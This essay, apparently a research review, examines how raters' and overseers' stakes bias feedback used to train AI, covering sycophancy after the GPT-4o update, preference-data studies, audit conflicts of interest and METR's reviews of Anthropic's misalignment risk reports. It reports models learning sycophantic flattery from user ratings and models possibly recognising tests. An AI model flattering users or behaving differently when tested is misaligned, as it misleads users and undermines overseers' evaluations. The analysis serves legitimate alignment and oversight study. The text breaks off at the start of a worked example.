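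The ratings are still not safe to use, because even a preference that comes from sincere agreement reflects one party's account of a quarrel, and the affirming answers left people less willing to repair it. Perry's commentary *In defense of social friction* (2026), which *Science* published alongside the paper, likewise concluded that sycophantic AI distorts social judgment. The uncertainty matters mainly for choosing a remedy, because measures against motivated reasoning will not help with users who simply believe they were right.

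### From a thumbs-up to a reward

Companies can train models directly on users' ratings, as OpenAI did with thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in the GPT-4o update it withdrew in 2025. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores each answer with several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like it. The model's behaviour depends on which signals the company includes and how it weights them.

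Adding a new signal can change which answer ranks first without changing any of the old scores. Suppose the blunt answer about the partner's messages scores 2 on the main signal and 1 on user approval, while the forgiving answer scores 1 and 3. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, the blunt answer leads by 1.8 to 1.4. If that weight falls to 60%, the forgiving answer leads by 1.8 to 1.6, and further training can then amplify that lead. OpenAI suspects that a shift like this made the update sycophantic.

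Before a release, OpenAI lets a small number of users try the new model and looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between answers shown side by side, and how much they use it. Its launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy. The company therefore used much the same kind of evidence to train the model and to check it. It finished releasing the update on a Friday, changed the model's instructions late on Sunday to limit the damage, and began restoring the old version on Monday.

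In its first statement, quoted by Willison (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In a longer account, it added that people had come to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice more than it had realised, and promised to treat problems of this kind as reasons to block a launch. The account did not measure how much the thumbs data alone contributed, or whether users asking about their own conduct clicked differently from everyone else. The episode is good evidence that such ratings are used in training, but it does little to establish how much harm they do there.

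The Decoder reports that Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft manager, said developers had deliberately trained a chatbot to be sycophantic after users reacted badly to honest assessments of their personalities. This is one person's account, but it is more relevant to the question of stakes because the users were certainly judging answers about themselves.

Users do not always give a thumbs-up to the answer they wanted at the time. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined ratings from users of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, and found that conversations with the potential to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. But the share was well below average where Claude had actually distorted the user's value judgments or actions. Perhaps some of these users already regretted what they had done, in which case a later rating would be more informative than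 an immediate one.

### What existing preference data show

The idea that models learn to flatter from human ratings is older than the GPT-4o episode. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) examined 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a set of preference labels that Anthropic collected from crowdworkers. The researchers had GPT-4 describe each pair of answers by 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more empathetic, and calculated how well each feature predicted the workers' choices. Agreement with the user's views was consistently among the best predictors. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. The workers also favoured truthful answers.

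In another test, Sharma and colleagues showed crowdworkers a user's mistaken belief and two replies, one correcting it and one convincingly agreeing with it. The workers usually chose the correction, but less reliably when the mistake was harder to spot. They had no stake in defending the belief because they did not hold it themselves. Some labels that favour sycophantic answers therefore come from judges who have been fooled, and a developer could not fix those labels by using judges with no personal stake.

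Later studies of personal advice found more mixed results. *ELEPHANT* (2025), a test of social sycophancy by a team that overlaps with Cheng's, compared preferred and rejected answers to 1,404 requests for personal advice. The preferred answers offered more emotional validation and used more indirect language, but they were no more likely to accept the user's framing. The preference therefore seems to be more for tact than for a favourable verdict.

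Bhattacharjee and colleagues separated appropriate from inappropriate agreement in three sets of preference labels. An AI grader judged whether each user's claim was sound and how much each answer agreed with that claim. The table gives the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer agreed more than the rejected answer, minus the share in which it agreed less, in percentage points.

| Dataset | Judges | All claims | Contested moral claims | Invalid moral claims |
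|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | +8.6 | +19.6 | +23.4 |
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers playing the user | +10.6 | +14.7 | +3.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | +3.3 | −2.3 |

Overall, the preference for agreement was weak, and much of it appeared in cases where the user was right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data do not support the simple explanation that people teach models to flatter because they generally prefer flattery. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), which tracks sycophancy through successive stages of training, also disputes that explanation.

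The column for invalid moral claims is the most relevant to users' stakes. Real users strongly preferred agreement when their moral claims were unfounded, while crowdworkers who only played the user preferred it slightly and the Community Alignment annotators did not prefer it. As the possible consequences of a claim increased from low to high, the preference for agreement rose from 7.8 to 16.3 points among Chatbot Arena's users but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 points among the crowdworkers.

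A personal stake would produce this pattern, but so could other differences between the datasets. The judges saw different questions and answers and worked under different instructions, and Chatbot Arena had the most users who seemed hostile to disagreement. Among its users who seemed open to disagreement, the preferred answer to an invalid claim of any kind was 3.5 points more likely to be the less agreeable one. So people rating answers to their own questions do not always reward a chatbot for agreeing with them.

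## People who know their choices will train an AI

Annotators usually know that a model will learn from their answers, and this may change how they answer. Some may try to teach the model a principle, some may try to make it treat people like themselves well, and some may decide that one person's answers hardly matter. Two research teams have studied these reactions using games with small sums of money. One found that people gave up money to train an AI to be fair. The other found that people trained an algorithm more generously only when it might later harm them, and more selfishly when they shared the training with others.

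### Giving up money to teach fairness

In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to split a sum of money with a responder, who accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. A responder who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but people often reject offers of less than about 30% of the total. Because responders give up money when they reject an offer, researchers use rejections to measure how much people care about fairness.

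*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five experiments in which some responders were told that their choices would train an AI to make offers. These participants changed their behaviour to teach the AI to make fair offers, whether or not they could benefit themselves. Each experiment had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, an article from the team's university, WashU. The St. Louis Post-Dispatch (2024) reported that when participants came back two or three days later, they still played as they had before, even though the researchers had told them that they were no longer training an AI. A developer who wants to know how annotators would answer if no model were learning from them should therefore ask different people.

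In the first experiment of *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023), people rejected unfair offers more often when they were told that their responses would train an AI. Each of the 213 participants responded to 24 proposed splits of $10. Offers ranged from $1 to $6, and $3 or less counted as unfair. Half of the offers came from an AI and half from other people, which made no reliable difference to the responses. Participants in the training group saw a picture of a webcam and a reminder that the AI was learning from them. They expected to face this AI in a second session, where the bonus rate would be three times as high. The difference in rejections of unfair offers between the training and control groups was about 0.36 standard deviations, calculated from the published test statistics.

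This could have been self-interest, since an AI that had learned to make better offers would earn them more in the second session. The researchers therefore ran a second experiment with 335 people, in which one group trained an AI that only other participants would face. This group rejected unfair offers more often than the control group by about 0.69 standard deviations, compared with 0.62 for people who expected to face the AI themselves. The difference between the two training groups could easily be due to chance.

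However, participants gave up little money by acting on principle. Rejecting a $3 offer cost a participant 15 cents, and only if the researchers drew that round for payment. With 24 rounds, the average cost was less than a cent. Treiman and colleagues acknowledge that people might behave differently with more at stake, and that those who trained an AI for others may have hoped others would do the same for them. Some of the effect may also have come from feeling watched, since the control group saw no webcam.

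In the experiments described above, teaching the AI to be fair could earn participants money later. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025), in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, changed this by having the AI learn to respond to offers instead of making them. Some participants would later make offers to the AI they had trained. They could earn the most by accepting every offer, which earned them money immediately and taught the AI to accept low offers from them later. Across three experiments, participants rejected unfair offers anyway.

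Treiman and colleagues conclude that people training an AI rely more on intuition than on deliberation. The result is good evidence that participants weren't carefully pursuing their own interests, but it is weaker evidence that they relied on intuition, because a person can also deliberate and decide to act on principle. It also doesn't establish that participants were trying to teach the AI anything, since people reject low offers when no AI is involved. Kool, one of the researchers, raised a similar doubt about the 2024 study in WashU's article: "They could just be taking the easy way out."

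### When the algorithm might harm its trainer

In *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Intergenerational Responsibility*, Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2022) had 161 students in Frankfurt play as dictators in the dictator game, where the receiver cannot reject the split. Both members of each pair first earned the same number of points by doing tedious tasks. The dictator then chose 30 times between two ways of dividing points. An algorithm learned from these choices and made a 31st choice on the dictator's behalf. The pair's pay depended equally on the algorithm's choice and on one of the dictator's own choices, which the researchers picked at random.

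All the dictators knew they were training an algorithm. The groups differed in whom the algorithm would affect and how. The table shows how often dictators chose the selfish option when it was better for them and worse for the receiver.

| What the algorithm's choices affected | Dictators | Selfish choices |
|---|---|---|
| The current pair | 34 | 66.0% |
| The current pair and a future pair | 34 | 68.3% |
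| The same, with extra pay for the dictator based on the future dictator's | 30 | 73.0% |
| The same, but with a 50% chance that the extra pay followed the future receiver's | 31 | 48.4% |
| The current pair, with a 50% chance of swapping the two payoffs | 32 | 58.2% |

Dictators became more generous when they might themselves receive a payment based on the future receiver's share, but not when they learned only that their choices would also affect strangers in the future. The possibility of this payment cut selfish choices from 73.0% to 48.4%. If these had been preference labels, the selfish option's lead in a Bradley–Terry reward model would have fallen from about one point to roughly zero. Dictators who might receive the payment also took about 41% longer per decision.

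The swap gave dictators a fairly weak financial reason to care about the receiver. A dictator who cared only about their own total expected pay would give the receiver's payoff a weight of 0.1, where 0 means ignoring the receiver and 0.5 means treating both players equally. The estimated weight rose by 0.16 in choices where the dictator was better off than the receiver, and by 0.29 where the dictator was worse off. Klockmann and colleagues suggest that uncertainty made dictators step back from their immediate interests. They compare this to John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", a thought experiment in which people choose principles for a society without knowing what position they will have in it. They also consider the possibility that anxious dictators overestimated their chance of losing out.

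When the swap applied only to the current pair, 58.2% of choices were selfish, compared with 66.0% without a swap, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The study found a strong effect only when a personal risk was combined with consequences for a future pair, so it does not show that having something to lose is enough to make people fair.

### One trainer among many

In these experiments one person trained the algorithm, whereas an AI company combines labels from many people. Annotators therefore usually have low pivotality, meaning that one person's answer has little effect on the final outcome. For example, someone who supplies 500 of 50,000 labels contributes 1% of the data.

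Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2025), in *Artificial intelligence, distributional fairness, and pivotality*, found that spreading responsibility over several people made their choices more selfish, and that the resulting algorithms favoured selfish decisions too. An earlier version, *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Diffused Pivotality* (Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval, 2022), reports results for 127 dictators in the same game. In conflicts of interest, 66.0% of choices were selfish when one dictator supplied all the training data, and 80.3% were selfish when 99 other people supplied the rest of the data. A reward model trained on these choices would score the selfish option about 0.7 points higher than the alternative in the first case and 1.4 points higher in the second.

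Sharing the training with just one other dictator had almost the same effect, and 80.1% of choices were selfish. If feedback work is similar, an annotator may feel less responsible as soon as a second person labels the same item, even if the dataset is small.

When an algorithm barely learns from a dictator's choices, those choices also barely affect the dictator's later pay, so taking the money now becomes relatively more attractive. To test this explanation, Klockmann and colleagues had 30 dictators each train an algorithm that decided only for another pair. These dictators had full responsibility for the algorithm but could not earn anything from its choice. They chose selfishly 68.5% of the time, about as often as dictators who trained an algorithm for themselves. This suggests that the loss of responsibility mattered more than the loss of income.

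The researchers also asked dictators to predict what algorithms trained by other people would choose. Those who expected selfish choices were more selfish themselves. The link was weaker and not statistically reliable among dictators who were one of 100 contributors. Klockmann and colleagues interpret this to mean that people with almost no influence do not need other people's selfishness as an excuse. But each group had only about 30 dictators, and the difference between the strongest and weakest links could be due to chance. The link may also exist because people expect others to behave as they do.

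The main result deserves more confidence than this, but it still needs a larger replication. Each group had 29 to 34 dictators, and some differences weakened when the researchers adjusted for age, gender and field of study. Both papers also use the same 34 people as their main comparison group. If those 34 were unusually generous by chance, the effect of sharing responsibility would look too large. The 30 dictators who trained an algorithm for another pair produced a similar result, which makes that less likely.

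### Who benefits from fairness, and who pays

Neither team found a reliable difference between people who trained an AI for themselves and people who trained one for others. They disagree about whether consequences for other people make a trainer fairer, partly because they made different comparisons. Treiman's team compared people who were training an AI with people who were not. All of Klockmann's dictators were training an algorithm, and knowing this may have made them more generous even before the researchers added any consequences for strangers. Some support for this comes from the dictators who trained the algorithm alone. They gave positive weight to the receiver's payoff even when the receiver was already better off, which Klockmann and colleagues describe as unusual.

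The games also involve different kinds of fairness. A responder who rejects $2 out of $10 is demanding a fair share for herself, and an AI that learns from her will make better offers to people in her position. A dictator has to give up money to be fair to somebody else. The dictators also had more to lose, since participants in their experiments earned about €13 to €14 on average, while rejecting an offer in the 2023 ultimatum games cost at most 15 cents.

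The results suggest that people are most willing to teach fairness when they give up little by doing so or when they can imagine being treated unfairly themselves. The 2025 ultimatum experiments fit this pattern less well, because participants taught an AI to reject low offers that they might later want to make. They seem to have acted on principle, or at least out of a habit of rejecting unfair offers, rather than self-interest.

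Suppose two annotators, one who rents her home and one who lets out flats, compare answers to the landlord who wants to keep a tenant's deposit. The renter is in a position like the responder's because she may one day benefit from a model that is fair to tenants, while the other annotator is more like the dictator because that fairness could cost him money. Both may believe they are teaching the model to be fair, so a developer cannot assume that reminding them of its future users would move their labels in the same direction.

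### From small sums to moral labels

None of these experiments asked people to judge written answers. The finding on shared responsibility is most relevant to someone who gains from a particular verdict and has little influence over the model, such as a user who rates advice about their own conduct. An annotator with nothing to gain from either answer has no selfish choice to excuse. Having little influence might still make that annotator careless, but the experiments did not test this.

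A label also differs from a choice about money because the judge usually gives up nothing by choosing the principled answer. An annotator who reads his partner's messages can still prefer an answer that bluntly calls this wrong. He might choose it because he believes it, or because he thinks chatbots are too forgiving and wants to correct them. In the second case, the label records what he wants the model to learn, which may not match his honest opinion of the two answers. This matters more if the developer treats labels as evidence than if it treats them as votes.

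Moral questions also leave more room for disagreement about what to teach. An even split is an obvious standard for dividing $10, but there is no equally obvious standard for judging a quarrel between partners. Treiman made this point to the St. Louis Post-Dispatch, adding that people will put their own preferences and biases into the systems they train. Some will do so with bad intentions. Treiman and colleagues recount that in 2016, Twitter users deliberately taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post racist and antisemitic messages, and the company had to shut down Tay's account within 16 hours.

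## Overseers with an interest in the verdict

Overseers often have more at stake than users or annotators. An employee who delays a launch may risk a bonus or promotion, and an outside reviewer who does so may lose the next contract. Benton (2026) argues in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that competition pushes every leading company to underinvest in safety because the consequences of falling behind are too severe. Share prices can add to the pressure. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Anthropic has filed an S-1, the document a company submits before selling shares to the public.

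The closest measurements of how such stakes affect a verdict come from research on lawsuits and audits, where people also weigh complicated evidence and stand to gain from one conclusion.

### Two sides reading the same file

Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, gave pairs of business students 27 pages about a collision between a car and a motorcycle. One student played the plaintiff, who was suing for $100,000, and the other played the defendant. Both knew that they had the same file and that a judge had ruled on it. Before negotiating, each student guessed the judge's award, which was $30,560, and earned a reward if the guess was close.

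The plaintiffs' guesses averaged about $21,800 higher than the defendants'. Since an inaccurate guess cost the students something, the gap looks more like sincere belief than a bargaining tactic. The gap was also expensive. Across the whole experiment, the two sides' guesses differed by about $6,600 in pairs that settled and $41,800 in pairs that did not. Each side paid $5,000 in legal fees for every five minutes without a settlement.

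Some pairs first had to list the weaknesses in their own case. Their guesses differed by only about $4,700, and 96% of them settled, compared with 65% of the other pairs. With 23 pairs in this group, the true gap could be anywhere from zero to $17,000. In earlier work by the same team, telling people about the bias had no effect. They expected their opponent to be biased but thought they were immune themselves.

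Judgments of fairness show a similar pattern to factual predictions such as guessing an award. Babcock and colleagues describe an experiment by Messick and Sentis in which one person had worked seven hours for $25, and participants said what a person who had worked ten hours should get. They named $35.24 on average when they were the ten-hour worker and $30.29 when someone else was. The ten-hour worker would get $35.71 under equal hourly pay and $25 under equal total pay, so people who had worked longer stayed close to the principle that paid them more.

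Experience does not seem to remove self-serving bias. Babcock and colleagues cite evidence of it in seasoned negotiators and trial lawyers. Babcock and Loewenstein review a field study in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (1997) that found it in negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. They trace the bias to selective evaluation of information, which matches Kunda's account of motivated reasoning.

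An overseer is usually not a party to a dispute, so experiments on auditors are a closer comparison. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) found in *Conflict of Interest and the Intrusion of Bias* that affiliation with one side was enough to bias people's judgments in that side's favour. The bias persisted when people were rewarded for accurate private judgments, which suggests that they believed their own slanted assessments. If so, an honest reviewer with a conflict of interest can still give a slanted verdict.

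### Auditors paid by the polluter

The best evidence on changing an auditor's incentives comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm that they choose and pay. Plants often paid less for an audit than it would have cost to take the readings, despite rules that look strict. The state can close a plant that submits no audit, auditors must recertify every two years, and no firm may audit the same plant more than three years in a row.

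Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the state regulator and 473 plants. For a randomly chosen half of the plants, they made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid auditors a flat fee from a central pool, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
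- An independent agency made unannounced visits to repeat some of the measurements. Each reading had a 20% chance of such a "backcheck".
- In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how accurate the backchecks showed them to be.

Under the old system, 29% of audits reported that pollution was within the legal limit when the backcheck showed that it was not. The changes reduced this by 23 percentage points, to about 6%. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come from replacing bad auditors with better ones. The plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest sites.

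Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each one contributed. They have some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped in its own right. They also warn that the results may not apply to other industries or countries.

Much of the false reporting was probably fraud rather than motivated reasoning. Readings clustered just below the legal limit, and the low prices of audits suggest that auditors sometimes took no measurements. The experiment shows how much a conflict of interest can distort verdicts, but not whether the auditors believed them. For someone who has to rely on an audit, the size of the distortion matters more than whether the auditor believed the verdict.

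### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic publishes reports on the risks of its own models. In August 2026 it gave a rating of "low" to the risk of harm in high-stakes settings from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend. The previous rating was "very low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the report. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its rating on several claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that the company is very unlikely to have missed severe, pervasive misalignment. One limitation Anthropic lists is that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

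METR, an organisation that evaluates AI companies' systems, reviewed this part of the report in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed on balance that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

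METR was also less reassured than Anthropic in two reviews of a different risk, that AI could dangerously speed up research and development. Anthropic called this risk "very low" in February, and METR (2026) replied in May that Anthropic's report did not adequately support that conclusion. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

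In all three cases, Anthropic's view was the more comfortable one for Anthropic. Motivated reasoning could explain this pattern, but the pattern does not show that it occurred. The litigation experiments could isolate the effect of having a stake because participants were randomly assigned to sides, whereas safety researchers choose where to work. People who are less worried about AI may be more willing to join a company that builds it.

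The gap has other possible explanations too. Anthropic's staff knew things that METR did not, because the October review was fairly brief and relied only on the company's internal report. METR was also partly answering a different question. Someone can correctly believe that a risk is low and still argue for it poorly, and in October and November the two organisations agreed on the level of risk. A company may also know about a weakness and play it down in public, which would be public relations rather than self-deception. Finally, Anthropic raised its own misalignment rating, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it always reaches the verdict that suits it.

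Honest reviewers can also disagree because the science is immature. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that no settled methods exist for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to combine it. Such ambiguity also makes motivated reasoning easier.

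### Weak feedback and the critics' own motives

Safety work may be especially prone to motivated reasoning because overseers seldom find out that they were wrong. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, concluded that experts' intuitions are trustworthy only where events follow regular patterns that the experts can learn from good feedback. Chess players get such feedback, since one who overrates an attack soon loses the game. But an overseer who approves a model that is too dangerous may never learn of the mistake, because even a model with an unacceptable chance of causing a catastrophe will probably not cause one.

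Suppose one overseer puts the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 1% and another puts it at 5%. A year without a catastrophe has a probability of 99% on the first view and 95% on the second, so it favours the first view by only about 1.04 to 1. Ten such years would favour the first view by about 1.5 to 1. An overseer could hold the more convenient view for a whole career without seeing strong evidence against it.

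Small biases can also accumulate over a long argument. If a risk estimate is the product of five probabilities, and an overseer lowers each by 15%, the result is less than half of what it should be (0.85⁵ ≈ 0.44), even though no single step would look unreasonable.

However, the same weak feedback also protects people who exaggerate the danger. A critic may have a reputation for foresight to defend, or an audience that expects alarm. Benton left Anthropic to join METR, and believes that humanity may not survive the arrival of AI systems smarter than any human. That belief may be correct, but anyone who has changed jobs because of a danger has a reason to avoid finding out that it was small.

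An evaluator may also be too friendly to the company it reviews. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the independence rules for accountants would probably require METR to withdraw from reviewing Anthropic. METR's staff therefore have reasons to lean in both directions, and nobody can tell from those reasons alone which way they lean.

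Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations, argues that outside scientists would still improve decisions because they would suffer from a catastrophe as much as anyone but gain much less than company employees from faster progress. The two groups' errors may not cancel out, though, and the company's errors matter more because it decides whether to release the model.

Cotra mainly proposes that evaluators publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other scientists can check the evaluators' judgment too. This would help with a biased reviewer of either kind, but evaluators need the company's permission to publish. For METR's November assessment, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. That may be a good reason, but readers have to trust METR's interpretation of evidence they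 cannot see.

### Who chooses and pays the reviewer

METR's reviews of Anthropic had some advantages over the old audits in Gujarat, but they lacked the main protections of the experiment.

| | Gujarat's old system | Gujarat experiment | METR's reviews of Anthropic, autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the reviewer | The plant | Chance | Anthropic, with METR's agreement |
| Who paid | The plant | A central pool | Nobody, for the September evaluation |
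| Power of the reviewed party | Could hire another auditor | Could not dismiss the auditor | Could edit, redact or veto the text, depending on the review |

In September, METR (2026) evaluated the model Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text. In October, Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but Jurkovic and colleagues report that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. The November terms were better for readers because Anthropic could redact only non-public information, and METR could disclose whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

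Working without pay removes one reason to please the company, but METR still needs access to the company's models and documents. Gyges quotes a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to give outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access, much as bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks. Gyges objects that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it. The Gujarat experiment suggests that this objection matters, because one of its changes was to stop plants from dismissing an auditor in the hope of a better report.

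According to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster, an Illinois law signed in July 2026 is the first state law to require large developers of the most advanced AI to have annual independent audits, starting in 2028. Those developers will no longer be able to refuse a review, but compulsory audits by outside firms can still have a conflict of interest, as Gujarat's old audits did. The Illinois audits will have the same conflict if AI developers choose and pay their auditors, which Duflo and colleagues describe as the normal arrangement in third-party auditing. A state could avoid this by assigning auditors at random and paying them from a fund to which all developers contribute.

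Backchecks would be harder to copy for AI. In Gujarat, an agency could return to a plant and measure the same pollutant in the same place, but no comparable measurement shows whether an AI system is misaligned. A second team could still repeat a random fifth of a developer's safety tests, or insert examples of rule-breaking behaviour into the developer's records and count how often the monitoring catches them. A regulator that wanted to reward auditors for accuracy would have to tie their pay to narrow checks like these, because nobody can yet measure the accuracy of a verdict that the overall risk is low.

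## How biased ratings become a biased model

A modest bias in people's ratings can become a large one in the model that learns from them. The harder developers push the model towards high-scoring answers, the more a small difference in score affects which answers it gives. The bias does the most damage when many raters share it, when impartial raters would be fairly evenly split, and when the model already gives both the answers the bias favours and the alternatives.

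### Why adding raters does not remove a shared bias

Suppose 60% of impartial raters prefer a candid answer and 40% prefer an affirming one that tells the user they did nothing wrong. A sample of 100 such raters will typically miss the true split by about five percentage points, and a sample of 10,000 by about half a point. The error shrinks as the developer adds raters because chance deviations towards each answer tend to offset each other.

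A shared bias does not shrink. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, give a simple formula for it. Let p₀ be the probability that an unbiased rater prefers an answer, f the fraction of labels that come from biased raters, and δ the amount by which the bias shifts their choices:

average preference = p₀ + fδ

Adding more raters with the same tendencies does not reduce the bias. If half of the raters are 15 points more likely to choose the affirming answer, its share rises from 40% to 47.5%, and collecting more labels only gives a more precise estimate of the inflated share. Majority voting can increase the bias. If each rater chooses the affirming answer 55% of the time, a majority of three raters chooses it 57% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 84% of the time.

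Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk wrote about raters under psychological strain and used illustrative numbers, but the formula holds whatever causes the bias. They also point out that raters who work under the same conditions may provide less information than the same number of independent raters. For example, if 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and answers within a group have a correlation of 0.1, the raters provide only about as much information as 48 independent raters. Nobody has measured this correlation among AI annotators.

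Unlike biased raters, careless raters who pick at random can pull the result towards 50–50 but not past it. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained reward models on data in which the preferred and rejected answers were swapped in a randomly chosen share of the labels. The average gap between the two answers' scores halved when about 16% of the labels were swapped for a small reward model and 33% for a larger one. Accuracy, the usual check, fell by only 0.9 points when 10% of the labels were swapped.

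Which labels were wrong also mattered. When Wu swapped the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest gaps in score, the reward signal almost disappeared, but swapping the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. This is a concern for moral feedback because people have the most freedom to reach the conclusion they want when a question is close.

### How training amplifies a lead in score

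Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training on a reward makes a behaviour more common. They assume that the developer maximises the reward while a penalty keeps the model close to the base model, meaning the model as it was before this stage of training. If training works perfectly, the new probability of an answer y is:

trained(y) = base(y) × e^(β·r(y)) / Z

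Here base(y) is the probability that the base model gives answer y, r(y) is the answer's reward, and β is the optimisation pressure, which is higher when the penalty is weaker. Z is the average of e^(β·r) over the base model's answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. In this idealised picture, training therefore only reweights answers the base model could already give, by a factor that grows exponentially with their reward.

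Let g(y) measure some behaviour, for example by being 1 if an answer affirms the user and 0 if it does not. Theorem 1 gives the change in how common the behaviour is:

average g after training − average g before = Cov(g, e^(β·r)) / Z

Cov is the covariance across the base model's answers. Since Z is always positive, the behaviour becomes more common exactly when this covariance is positive, meaning that answers that show the behaviour tend to have higher weights. For a yes-or-no behaviour, the covariance is positive when answers that show it have a higher average weight than the rest.

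When the pressure is low, the weights are close to a straight-line function of the reward, and the result becomes simpler:

change in average g ≈ β × Cov(g, r)

Affirming answers then become more common if they earn a higher average reward than candid answers. Comparing averages can fail under strong optimization pressure, because exponential weighting by reward gives most of the weight to a few top-scoring answers.

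Developers can also use a reward model without further training, by generating N answers and keeping the one with the highest score. For this method, called best-of-N, Shapira and colleagues prove a similar result:

change in average g = N × Cov(g, U^(N−1))

U(y) is the share of the base model's answers that score no higher than y. As N grows, U^(N−1) becomes tiny for all but the highest-scoring answers, so best-of-N makes affirmation more common when affirming answers are overrepresented among them. Best-of-N uses only the ranking of the scores, so even a very small lead in score can have a large effect.

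### When raters' bias reaches the reward

The next step is to connect the reward to the people who supplied the labels. Shapira and colleagues consider questions in which the user reveals a false belief, and divide the possible answers into those that agree with it and those that correct it. They define labeller bias using only pairs that contain one answer of each kind. If P is the probability that raters prefer the agreeing answer in such a pair, the bias is:

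B = average of ln(P / (1 − P)) over these mixed pairs

B is the average log-odds that raters prefer an agreeing answer to a correcting one. The log-odds are zero for an even split and about 0.41 when the agreeing answer wins 60 to 40. If the Bradley–Terry model describes the raters' choices exactly and the developer has unlimited data, B equals the average reward for agreeing answers minus the average reward for correcting ones. A positive B then makes the trained model more sycophantic under low optimization pressure.

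B is an average, so it can differ from the share of comparisons that agreeing answers win. Suppose 90% of agreeing answers beat corrections 60 to 40, while the other 10% are so fawning that they lose 99 to 1. Agreement wins 54% of the comparisons, but the heavy losses pull B down to about −0.09. Very low pressure would make agreement slightly rarer. At a pressure of 5, however, agreeing answers would rise from half of the total to 87%, because the fawning ones would almost disappear and the others would become much more common. A developer who checked only the average reward would miss this increase.

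Real reward models do not match raters' choices exactly. Shapira and colleagues prove that a positive B still guarantees a reward gap in favour of agreement if

B > ε / (δ(1 − δ))

where ε is the reward model's average error on mixed pairs, and all of the actual and predicted probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ (this δ is unrelated to the one in the earlier formula). The condition is demanding. If δ is 0.1 and the average error is two percentage points, B must exceed 0.22, which corresponds to agreement winning about 55 to 45.

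Raters might favour answers that agree with the user because agreement seems kinder or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is therefore strongest when the same person writes the question and labels the answers, though they did not test this. The same reasoning applies to users who rate advice about their own conduct, who have a stake in the answer as well as the belief behind the question.

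Shapira and colleagues define sycophancy as agreement with a false belief, so applying these results to moral affirmation is an extension. The mathematics carries over easily, because Theorem 1 and the best-of-N result hold for any measurable behaviour, and the definition of B needs only a way to sort answers into two groups. The standard for when agreement is a mistake does not carry over. A developer can look up whether muscle turns into fat, but has to make a moral judgment to decide whether a user deserved reassurance. The penalty on agreement that Shapira and colleagues propose would also depend on that judgment.

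### A worked example

Suppose a user skipped a friend's wedding for a work trip and asks whether that was wrong. Half of the base model's answers affirm the user and half are candid. Impartial raters prefer the candid answer 60% of the time. Having a stake adds 0.6 to the log-odds that a rater chooses the affirming answer. The optimisation pressure is 5.

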